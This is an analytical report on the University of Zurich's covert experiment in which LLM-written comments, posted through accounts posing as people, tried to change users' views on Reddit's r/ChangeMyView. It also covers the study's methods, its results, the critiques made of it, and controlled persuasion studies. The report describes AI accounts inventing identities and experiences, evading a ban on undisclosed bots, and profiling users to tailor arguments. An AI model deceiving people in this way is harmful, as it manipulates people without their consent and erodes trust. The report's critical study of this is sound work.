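# The University of Zurich AI persuasion experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

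## The forum, the hidden AI accounts and how they came to light

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers used large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, to write arguments against members' opinions, and posted them through accounts that posed as people, some with invented life stories. They reported in an unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as comments by ordinary users. No one on the forum had consented. The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. An outcry followed, and within days the researchers gave up their plan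 to publish.

### How ChangeMyView works

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish musician, founded CMV in January 2013, when he was 17. He had noticed that his friends all thought in similar ways, and wondered where someone would go to find opposing views. By spring 2025 the forum had about 3.8 million subscribers.

A discussion starts when someone, the original poster (OP), posts a view and their reasons for holding it. The OP must then respond to challengers within three hours. Direct replies to the post, called root-level comments, must challenge or question at least one aspect of the view. This rule doesn't apply to replies to other comments, where members may side with the OP or argue with one another.

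When a comment changes a reader's view, the reader replies with a delta, the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics, and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot tallies the deltas and keeps a leaderboard. The forum's instructions, as quoted by The Next Web (2019), say that any user whose view has changed should award a delta, although descriptions of the forum usually mention only the OP. A delta can also go to a comment further down a thread. *Can AI Change Your View?* reproduces a thread about higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects, in which one commenter objected that public goods should not follow supply and demand. The OP disputed this, and the delta went to the next reply. A raw count of deltas can therefore include those from users other than the OP, and those given for small adjustments as well as full reversals.

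Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that CMV also bans undisclosed AI-generated content and undisclosed bots. The researchers admitted to the moderators that they had broken this rule.

Scholars took an interest in CMV's deltas long before the Zurich team arrived. Outsiders usually can't see when someone has been persuaded, but on CMV the persuaded person uses a delta to mark the argument responsible. Caplan (2015), in *change my view*, published a letter from a moderator who offered the forum's record of thousands of debates for research on debating tactics. The following year, a group led by Chenhao Tan published a study based on 20,626 CMV posts and 1,260,266 comments, a collection that researchers still use. *I understand your perspective* (2026) gives a newer reason to use it, which is that everything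 in the collection dates from before 2016, so no LLM can have written any of it.

*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) attributes the forum's usefulness to its strict moderation and good-faith debate, and lists earlier work on how people offer evidence and how debaters adapt their language to each other. OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Those projects used what members had already written, while the Zurich team posted in live discussions. DuhChappers, a moderator, told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to supply data and help, especially to researchers who ask beforehand.

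### From the first comments to the public post

The experiment began in November 2024, during the US election season, when traffic on CMV was heavy. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the AI accounts argued about whether breed or owner is to blame for aggressive pit bulls, whether living with one's parents is an answer to the housing crisis, and whether diversity programmes were bound to fail. In their draft, written while the experiment was running, the researchers promised to tell the community about it once it ended.

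The researchers contacted the moderators on Monday 17 March 2025. Logan MacGregor, who had recently become a moderator, found the message at about six in the morning while checking the forum's mail before work. He later described that morning and the following weeks on Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, in the episode *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* (2025). The researchers wrote that they had used multiple accounts, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule but argued that the subject's importance to society justified it. They also asked to debrief the forum by telling members that they had been studied and why.

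Members heard nothing for forty days. The moderators at first asked one another whether the message was real. MacGregor credited the researchers with answering questions quickly. The researchers handed over the account names and the ethics committee's papers, and the moderators confirmed that AI had generated the comments. But the moderators decide almost everything by consensus, and he estimated that they needed about a week to settle on a response. They wrote a complaint to the university, which went through several drafts. They also asked the researchers to apologize and promise not to publish, but the researchers refused at that stage.

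Early on Saturday 26 April, the moderators published a post about the experiment. It listed the accounts that were still active and linked to the researchers' draft, but did not name the researchers. Reddit then suspended the accounts.

### How many accounts and comments

Published figures for the size of the operation differ, mostly because they count different things. The researchers stated the number of accounts in their own Reddit comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives the most exact total for the number of comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of the AI comments that Reddit later authorised the moderators to release.

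| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 34 accounts | All the accounts the team tried to launch | The researchers, in Ho |
| 21 accounts | Those that Reddit shadow-banned within the first two weeks | The researchers, in Ho |
| 13 accounts | Those that remained and carried on posting | The researchers, in Ho |
| 33 accounts | Those with comments in the released archive | Jaidka and Ahmed |
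| 1,783 comments | The whole output over roughly four months | The Decoder |
| 1,532 comments | Those in the released archive, spread over 1,515 threads | Jaidka and Ahmed |
| 1,061 posts | Posts the team had commented on by the time of its draft | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| 478 posts | Those of the 1,061 that nobody later deleted, and on which the results rest | *Can AI Change Your View?* |

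A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but no one else can see its posts. The 33 accounts in the archive must include at least 20 that Reddit had shadow-banned, and some of their comments may never have been read. MacGregor, who recalled that about 31 accounts were launched, publicly listed the closed ones when a member asked about them.

The figure of "about 1,700" comments, which Ho attributed to the moderators, and the "more than 1,700" in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* both appear to be rounded from 1,783. The Decoder did not say who counted the comments, but MacGregor traced the 1,700 to the researchers' own draft, so the total probably comes from the team. It also fits the team's statement that the surviving accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, if that average covers all the accounts combined, since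 1,783 comments over four months is about 15 a day.

The archive falls 251 comments short of that total. Jaidka and Ahmed don't explain why, but some comments may have been deleted before the release. The archive also has 1,515 threads, far more than the 1,061 posts in the draft. This is partly because the draft stops before the experiment did and the archive includes the banned accounts. The archive also spans five subreddits (Reddit's word for its forums), so some of its comments lie outside CMV. It is unclear whether these factors explain the whole difference.

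### Whether anyone noticed

*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that throughout the experiment, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have produced the comments. The researchers took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could "seamlessly blend into online communities".

Reddit's own systems, however, hid 21 of the 34 accounts (62 percent) within two weeks. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, according to a Reddit spokesperson, the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. This doesn't contradict the researchers' sentence, which was about users, but it weakens the conclusion they drew, because the accounts that nobody challenged were mainly the ones Reddit's systems had not hidden.

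Reddit's filter may have caught the accounts by how they behaved rather than by how they wrote. The spokesperson talked about detecting inauthentic accounts, which is a wider category than AI-written text. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, wrote that the company had not known about the experiment beforehand. Thirteen of the experiment's accounts kept posting until it ended, and Reddit said afterwards that it had refined its automated tools.

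At least one user became suspicious of one of the accounts. MacGregor told Community Signal that, before he became a moderator, he kept encountering it in discussions he had joined. He first thought it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign, but its comments did not fit that theory, and he concluded that it was a bot. He did not report it, and later said that he felt bad about this.

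His story shows how the researchers' sentence could be true and still mislead. They could read the public replies to their comments, but they could not see the reports that members send to moderators or learn of suspicions that members kept private. The draft describes no survey or other attempt to find out what readers had thought. MacGregor's evidence is also limited, because it is one person's recollection of one account out of 13, given after he had learned the answer. It is enough to show that silence on the forum did not mean that every reader was fooled, but not how many were.

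Most members were probably fooled, at least by any single comment. The reporter for The Atlantic read dozens of the comments, knowing that AI had written them, and still found most "reasonable and genuine enough". MacGregor became suspicious because he kept running into the same account, and few members would have had that chance. The 13 accounts together posted 10 to 15 comments a day, about one each, on a forum that received 7,000 posts a day by the researchers' estimate and tens of thousands of comments a day by MacGregor's. He doubted that the moderators could have followed up a report even if he had made one. They had recruited him partly because their queue of reported comments was getting too long.

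The experiment is decent evidence that a small operation that posts slowly and has a person check each comment can last for months on a closely moderated forum. It is much weaker evidence about the large botnets the researchers warned of. Those would have to post far more often, or through far more accounts, which would give the filters and regular users many more chances to catch them.

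## The field experiment: how it was run and what it measured

The Zurich researchers wanted to test LLM persuasion on people who did not know they were being tested. Many earlier experiments had used paid participants who knew that researchers were observing them. In Reddit comments that Ho quoted, the team argued that such studies "can't simulate how users behave when unaware of persuasive attempts", which is how people would encounter a real propaganda campaign. So the team built a largely automated system that selected new posts on CMV, wrote replies and posted them. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their draft paper, describes the system and illustrates it with the thread about teachers' pay.

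### From a new post to a reply

The system first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, with web search to check whether someone could answer each post using only knowledge from before 2024. The team skipped posts that depended on later events because the earliest training cutoff among the models was December 2023.

Each remaining post then went at random into one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the LLMs received only the post's title and text.
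- **Personalization:** the LLMs also received the OP's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as another LLM had guessed them.
- **Community Aligned:** the replies came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

The researchers balanced the assignment by topic and by a standard readability score, so that each condition would get a similar mix of posts.

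For Personalization, an LLM guessed the five traits from the OP's last 100 posts and comments. In instructions included in their preregistered plan, the researchers told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. This was false, as the political scientist Kevin Munger pointed out in *do not worry about ethical implications*.

The system then generated 16 candidate replies. The Generic and Personalization conditions used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, while Community Aligned used only a specially trained version of GPT-4o. Another LLM compared the drafts in pairs, keeping the one it judged better each time until one remained. In the teacher-pay illustration, the winning reply opens by arguing that higher pay for some subjects would make the shortage worse.

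A semi-automated account posted the winning comment after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours, centred on 15 minutes. The researchers wrote that one of them reviewed every comment. But the registered plan, which Munger quoted, allowed the review "before or shortly after" publication, so an OP could have read a comment before anyone on the team had checked it. The researchers planned to delete any comment that the reviewer found unethical or that revealed that AI had written it, and to discard the post from the data.

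The accounts seldom returned to a discussion. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed has almost exactly one comment per thread. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a single prepared comment and provides little evidence about LLMs that argue back and forth.

### The results

The team measured the persuasive rate, the share of comments that received a delta. For the human baseline, they took ordinary users' root-level comments and counted each one as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the replies below it. In the teacher-pay thread, for example, the objection about supply and demand counts as a success, although the delta went to a later reply. This can inflate the human baseline, because a root-level comment can get credit for a delta that someone else earned. The researchers didn't specify whether they scored the AI comments the same way.

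| Condition | Persuasive rate | 95% interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | n/a | n/a |

The AI rates are based on the 478 posts that remained out of 1,061. The claim of "three to six times" the human rate comes from rounded figures, and the unrounded ones give 3.3 to 6.7 times.

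The researchers published rates without counts, so the counts and tests from here on are the present author's own arithmetic. An even split of 478 posts puts about 159 in each condition. The published rates then imply roughly 29 deltas for Personalization, 27 for Generic and 14 for Community Aligned, about 70 in all. (Groups of 161, 161 and 156 posts would reproduce all three rates to the decimal.)

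Personalization beat Generic by two deltas, or 1.2 percentage points. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 7 points in Generic's favour to about 9 points in Personalization's, so the experiment can't show whether guessing at an OP's age and politics helped, hurt or did nothing. The Decoder wrote that personalized AI had "the highest persuasive power", but a difference of two deltas is weak evidence for that.

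Community Aligned earned about half as many deltas as either Personalization or Generic. If it were as persuasive as the other condition in each comparison, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in 50 for Personalization and one time in 25 for Generic. With three pairs to compare, this is fair but not strong evidence that Community Aligned was less persuasive. The reason is unclear because it differed from Generic both in its extra training and in its use of GPT-4o alone.

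In their public announcement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators raised a broader version of this problem, objecting that the use of several LLMs for different parts of the work made it doubtful whether the findings were sound. They were right about Community Aligned, and the mixture of models also rules out any ranking of the individual models. The mixture matters much less for comparing Personalization with Generic, since both used the same three models, or for judging whether the system as a whole outdid ordinary commenters. Outsiders can't resolve the problem using the released comments, because the archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each one.

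The Decoder also reported a total of 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7 percent. The rate across the 478 analysed posts was about 14.6 percent. That leaves about 67 deltas for the remaining 1,305 comments, or about 5 percent. Shadow bans explain part of the drop, because comments from the banned accounts could hardly win deltas. The larger total also includes replies to posts that later disappeared. The two counts may follow slightly different rules, but the published rates seem to describe the more successful part of the operation. The overall rate is still nearly three times the human baseline.

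### The 99th percentile and existential risk

To get the percentiles, the researchers calculated a persuasive rate for every user who had posted at least 30 comments on CMV in the year before the experiment. Users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began counted as experts. The Personalization condition, at 18.0 percent, had a higher rate than 99.4 percent of all these users and 98.2 percent of the experts. The researchers reported that the result remained similar when they varied both thresholds.

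A high rank on CMV is easier to reach than it sounds, because most users rarely win a delta. In a sample of threads from 2013 to 2015, *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that 91.3 percent of users had no deltas and 1.1 percent had three or more. Unlike the Zurich ranking, that sample isn't limited to frequent commenters. But if every user's comments each had a 2.7 percent chance of winning a delta, about 44 percent of users with exactly 30 comments would still have none.

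Ranking the AI comments among experts is a more demanding test than comparing them with the average human comment, and they still did well on it. The human baseline is a low standard of skill, since about a quarter of the experts had rates above the 9.0 percent of Community Aligned, more than three times the rate of the average human comment.

The researchers described the ranks of Personalization as "critically approaching thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks", meaning threats to the survival of humanity. They cited *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper grades AI systems on performance and generality. The performance scale compares them with adults who have the relevant skill, and its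 Level 4 begins at the 99th percentile. The generality scale separates systems that do one kind of task from systems that do a wide range of them.

The existential concerns apply to systems that reach Level 4 or higher on most cognitive tasks, because an AI that can broadly outperform its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. A narrow system can pass the 99th percentile without raising these concerns. Morris and colleagues put the chess computer Deep Blue at Level 4 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold at Level 5, and they expect the risks of narrow AI to come mainly from what people do with it.

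Winning deltas with single comments on one forum is a narrow task. The Zurich remark uses the percentile from the cited paper's first scale but omits the second scale, so the paper doesn't support it. The paper does list persuasion among the potentially dangerous abilities that AI tests might cover, and a cheap system that persuades well could help someone run a propaganda campaign. The researchers discussed that risk of misuse separately, and with better justification.

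### Whether the AI comments were better than human ones

Chance doesn't explain the gap between the AI comments and the human baseline. Even the lower end of the interval for Community Aligned, 5 percent, is above the upper end of the human interval, 3 percent. It is much less certain whether the comparison between the two groups of comments was fair.

The team randomly assigned posts only among the three AI conditions. It did not randomly choose posts to receive human-written replies from the same accounts, so the comparison with humans is observational, and other differences between the AI comments and the rest could have contributed to the gap. The team also left no random group of posts without a comment from its accounts, so nobody can tell how often an AI comment changed a view that would otherwise have stayed the same, and how often it won a delta that a human would have earned later.

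Munger called the loss of 583 posts, 55 percent of the total, a classic case of post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers select data based on something that happened after the intervention. He thought it could explain the whole effect. The loss might inflate the rates because an OP who loses interest may delete the post, and was never likely to award a delta. The remaining posts would then be more likely to earn a delta for any commenter, human or AI. The size of the distortion depends on whether the team also removed deleted posts from the human baseline, which is unclear from the draft.

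Even if none of the 583 discarded posts produced a delta, the AI comments would have about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts. That is a rate of 6.6 percent, still about 2.4 times the human baseline of 2.7 percent. Munger's objection therefore holds against the size of the effect, which could shrink by more than half, but deletion alone can't explain all of it. The Community Aligned result is less secure, because on the same assumption its rate falls to about 4 percent, close enough to the baseline that chance could explain the difference.

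The AI comments also had the advantage of arriving early, when an OP is still reading and has seen few other arguments. The researchers wrote, without giving figures, that their results held when they controlled for the time between post and comment, and were consistent across topics and levels of readability. They also compared the overall human rate in the year before the experiment with the rate during it and found no significant difference (p = 0.10), so an unusually bad few months for human commenters probably doesn't explain the results. These checks don't show whether the baseline included posts about recent news, which the AI accounts avoided.

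The median AI comment in the archive is 226 words long, and each was chosen from 16 drafts in a tournament. Munger argued that very few people on the forum would take the time to write as much, and he called the 99th-percentile claim "completely meaningless" because the researchers controlled for neither effort nor truth. His criticism is sound if the claim is that LLMs argue better than people who try equally hard, since testing that would have required human comments of similar length and care. But "completely meaningless" goes too far, because someone who worries about automated propaganda wants to know how a cheap system compares with the comments people actually write, and its capacity for sustained effort is part of the worry. The researchers also reported no results for replies posted without the tournament, so the contribution of the 16 drafts is unknown.

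Munger's point about truth is harder to answer, because the AI accounts could claim whatever experience suited the argument, while an honest commenter can draw only on their own. The Decoder reported that one account claimed to have been a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. An OP who gave a delta to such a comment may have been persuaded more by the claimed experience than by the reasoning. The experiment had no condition that barred invented experience, so its results can't be used to tell how much of the persuasion came from skill at argument and how much from lying.

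Cory Alpert and David Adams of the University of Melbourne, in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (2025), faulted the study for having no controls for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the workings of CMV's reward system. The complaint about deleted posts is correct, as the arithmetic above shows. Trolls and carelessly awarded deltas are less serious problems, since human commenters had to deal with them too. They make any persuasive rate harder to interpret, but they don't obviously favour the AI comments.

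Alpert and Adams also suggested that the researchers might have tested the ability of LLMs to persuade other LLMs. If some of the OPs were bots, then some of the deltas did not come from a changed human mind. Nobody has measured how common this was, but the Zurich accounts showed that CMV's ban on undisclosed bots doesn't keep them out. If LLMs also wrote some of the supposedly human comments in the baseline, and LLM comments really do better, then the true human rate is lower than the 2.7 percent baseline.

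The AI comments probably earned deltas at a higher rate than the average human comment on the forum. The estimate that their rate was three to six times as high is much less certain, and the experiment can't show that better arguments caused the difference.

### What a delta measures

A strength of the Zurich data is that a delta normally comes from the person who held the view and chose to defend it in public. The moderators wrote that the research "demonstrates nothing new" and pointed to OpenAI's tests on a copy of the forum, but according to Alpert and Adams, OpenAI recruited testers to evaluate posts.

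The delta is still a crude measure. An OP either gives one or doesn't, however far their view has moved, and some deltas may simply be a polite way to thank a commenter or end a discussion. Chenhao Tan's group counted only deltas from OPs in *Winning Arguments* (2016), its study of the forum, but the Zurich draft doesn't make clear whether the Zurich researchers did the same. They also mentioned that their accounts had gathered more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. That suggests that readers liked the comments, but it doesn't show that the comments persuaded them.

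The original posters who award deltas are also unusual in having asked for counterarguments, so the 18 percent rate is a poor predictor of how the same comments would affect voters who haven't.

The team also did not measure how strongly the OPs held their views before the discussion, or ask them again later to see whether the changes had lasted. Researchers who work with consenting participants can do both. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports one such experiment, in which between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of conversations with an AI remained after a month. If the changes on CMV faded at a similar pace, more than half of the effect would have disappeared within a month of the delta. The Zurich team could not easily have tested this, because a questionnaire before or after the discussion would have revealed the experiment.

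## What the released comments and controlled studies add

### What the AI accounts wrote

The Zurich accounts often argued from invented personal experience. Retraction Watch, citing the moderators' post, reported that one account posed as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Other inventions were more ordinary. In one comment, an account accused an OP of favouring rule by intellectuals, then mentioned a job in tech and some construction workers who were good at explaining social issues.

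Jaidka and Ahmed, who quote that last comment, measured how common such claims were in the archive of 1,532 AI comments. They gave each comment separately to Meta's LLM Llama 3.3 70B, with written definitions of what to look for, and had it mark the passages that matched.

| What the LLM looked for | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| A first-person claim to an identity | 42.9% |
| A reference to the reader's identity | 46.1% |
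| Either of these | 67.2% |
| An appeal to an outside source | 74.8% |
| An appeal to personal experience | 64.7% |
| A claim to formal credentials | 3.9% |
| Disagreement with the reader | 93.3% |
| Agreement or concession | 72.6% |

Nearly two-thirds of the comments were labeled as using personal experience, which requires a first-person claim based on direct experience. An LLM has no such experience, so if the labels are right, these comments rested partly on something made up. A much smaller share, 42.9 percent, claimed an identity, and very few comments claimed a degree or a professional qualification, so most of the inventions were anecdotes.

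The 67.2 percent figure is less reliable as a measure of how often the accounts appealed to a reader's identity. The published examples of references to the reader's identity include "Teenagers", from a comment about young people and mental health diagnoses, and "American tourists", from one about the alliance between the United States and Europe. The comments discuss these groups, but nothing suggests that the OP belonged to either. The label therefore can't show how often the accounts used what they had guessed about a reader.

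The high rate of disagreement results mostly from CMV's rule for root-level comments. A more informative finding is that at least 66 percent of the comments combined disagreement with some concession.

Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels by reading 50 comments that Llama had marked and 50 that it had not, and found no systematic errors. For the labels covering sources, experience and disagreement, they relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme and did no separate check on this archive. They most thoroughly tested a third set of labels, which covered eight faulty shortcuts in reasoning, such as treating one vivid case as proof that something is common. Two people reviewed 400 of Llama's decisions, and Jaidka and Ahmed rewrote the instructions in response. In a second round, Llama's agreement with the two reviewers was 0.90 and 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement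 and 0 is what chance would produce. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that these scores are probably too high, because the second round reused the 400 cases that had shaped the new instructions.

Their summary singles out confirmation bias, the habit of ignoring evidence against one's own view, as especially common. But they found it in 24.4 percent of comments, less often than four of the other shortcuts.

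Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the AI comments with findings from earlier studies of human counterarguments on CMV. Most of the human arguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on personal experience than on outside sources. The AI comments look unusual by comparison, but the human comments came from other threads, so differences in topic or date may explain part of the gap. Jaidka and Ahmed call for a comparison within the same threads.

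None of this shows which tactics worked, because the archive doesn't label comments by condition or model, and the analysis doesn't link them to deltas. A tactic that appears in most of the comments may have helped, hurt or made no difference. To find out, researchers need to change one feature of an argument at a time, as they can in controlled experiments.

### What makes an AI argument persuasive

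Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led the largest set of these experiments, which *Science* published in 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In total, 76,977 British adults took part. They rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 LLMs that tried to move them towards a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The team measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between these people and a control group that had no such conversation.

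Personalization made little difference. The team gave some LLMs the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included traits such as age, gender and party. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of roughly 9 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the United States. GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration in one experiment (1,862 participants) and on the role of teachers' political views in schools in another (1,819). All the approaches shifted opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

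The Reddit result, in which Personalization beat Generic by about two deltas, fits this pattern but adds little evidence for it. If personalization raised the delta rate by 5 percent, about the same proportion as in Hackenburg's experiments, the rate would go from 16.8 to about 17.6 percent. By this report's calculation, an experiment would need more than 30,000 posts in each condition, compared with about 160 in the Zurich experiment, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase.

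Hackenburg's team also tested methods similar to two other parts of the Zurich system. One was extra training on successful examples, as in the Community Aligned condition. Training LLMs on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round produced a gain of 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Imitating persuasive examples may not help much, though that doesn't explain why Community Aligned did so much worse than Generic.

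The other was the tournament among 16 drafts. Hackenburg's team generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a model trained to predict opinion change picked the best. This added 2.3 points for open-source LLMs with only basic conversational training, but just 0.6 points for LLMs already extensively trained by their developers. The Zurich system mostly used such models, so its tournament may have contributed only modestly.

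Claims that at least looked like facts made more difference. LLMs instructed to focus on information and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those instructed simply to be persuasive. Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the information prompt. But the information prompt also made claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when it focused on information, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because an LLM explicitly instructed to fabricate was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

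About three-quarters of the Zurich comments appealed to outside sources, so the amount of information they offered is a plausible reason for their success. Jaidka and Ahmed did not check whether the sources existed or supported the claims. The Atlantic reported that some of the AI comments gave some credence to the false theory that a controlled demolition brought down the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001.

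The experiments also help estimate how much a single comment can change opinion. Hackenburg's team found conversations 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. The median Zurich comment was slightly longer than 200 words. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but the two results may be compatible. Argyle's team measured much smaller effects, so a gain of 41 to 52 percent would have been about 1 to 2 points, and they had designed their experiments to detect differences of 2 points or more.

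### AI against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, which neither of those projects did. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, who had agreed to take part in a study but were not told whether their partner was a person or an LLM. The human persuaders competed for cash, and the debaters among them chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

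| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coaching let 43 of the 56 debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

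The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared entirely when the researchers limited its replies to about the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The amount of information therefore probably accounts for much of its lead.

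This partly supports Munger's complaint that the Zurich researchers compared AI with people who had put in less effort. It doesn't show how determined human commenters would have done on CMV, because the debaters had to type while someone waited, and the software stopped them from pasting text. CMV members can spend an hour on a reply and look up sources, although most evidently don't.

A smaller study, *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), found no AI advantage. Its 200 Hebrew-speaking participants discussed five policy questions on the messaging app Telegram or read short paragraphs about them. The researchers told them in advance whether their partner was a person or a bot. People changed 19.2 percent of their yes-or-no answers after talking with the bot and 23.6 percent after talking with a person. With only 50 people in each condition, the study could have missed a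 moderate difference. The design may also have removed the AI's main strength, because a second LLM shortened each of the bot's messages and rewrote it in the participant's own style.

The large experiments support the Reddit finding that AI can out-argue most people in writing, but they can't confirm that it is three to six times as persuasive, because they mostly report the average change in opinion, while delta rates count successes. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone changed their minds a little or that a few people changed their minds a lot.

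The closest comparison to the Reddit experiment involves participants who initially opposed the position their partner argued for. In Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, 48 percent of those who talked with AI ended up supporting that position, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked with different groups of people. The AI was therefore about 1.4 to 2 times as successful. The ratio on Reddit was larger, but the AI there was compared with members' ordinary comments rather than with people paid to persuade.

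Most of the change didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The loss was much steeper than the earlier experiments found after one month, and is another reason not to treat a delta as a permanent change of mind.

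### Tests without hidden accounts

OpenAI had already built a persuasion test from CMV data without posting anything on the forum. It described the test in the system card, or safety report, for its o3-mini model (OpenAI, 2025). The company collected CMV posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 grades.

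GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, meaning that a randomly chosen AI reply had an 80 to 90 percent chance of getting a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI concluded that its models were not clearly superhuman. The Zurich team's percentiles, which reached the 99th, rank delta rates against those of individual users, so the two don't measure the same thing.

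OpenAI's comparison with human writing was stricter than the Zurich one in one way, because it used persuasive human replies while the Zurich baseline included every ordinary root-level comment. But OpenAI's evaluators judged arguments about someone else's opinion, and an argument can seem strong to a bystander without persuading the person who holds the view. Deltas are the better measure of whether that person was persuaded.

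OpenAI had used the test to help rate models for persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks. In April 2025, shortly before the Zurich experiment became public, OpenAI announced it would instead handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe took this as a sign that OpenAI no longer treated persuasion as a core risk category. The framework ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement.

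*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a bot in live ten-minute group chats about AI in healthcare, using recruited participants. At three points in each chat, the bot compared the conversation with a prepared list of arguments and introduced one that nobody had mentioned. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 participants, the researchers disclosed to some groups that the bot was an AI by naming it "Alex (AI Moderator)".

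Those groups raised an average of 16.6 distinct arguments, compared with 15.4 in groups without a bot. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, it had no significant effect on the main measure, with or without the AI label. The label itself made no significant difference. However, participants in most of the groups with a bot felt that the discussion represented people's views less well.

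Vuk and colleagues counted arguments and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so their bot study isn't a direct substitute for the Zurich experiment. Natasha Goel, a doctoral researcher at the University of Toronto, addressed that question more directly in a study she described in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025). Participants with false or unsupported political beliefs talked with ChatGPT, but the researchers told each of them that their partner was a human expert, a layperson, or ChatGPT. The conversations changed beliefs even among people who knew they were talking to ChatGPT. Overall, 29 percent of participants switched to a more accurate belief.

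People who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs more, which gives some reason to suspect that the false identities on CMV raised the delta rate. The effect there may have been small, since few of the archived comments claimed credentials. Nobody has tested whether an invented anecdote works the same way.

### How commentators read the result

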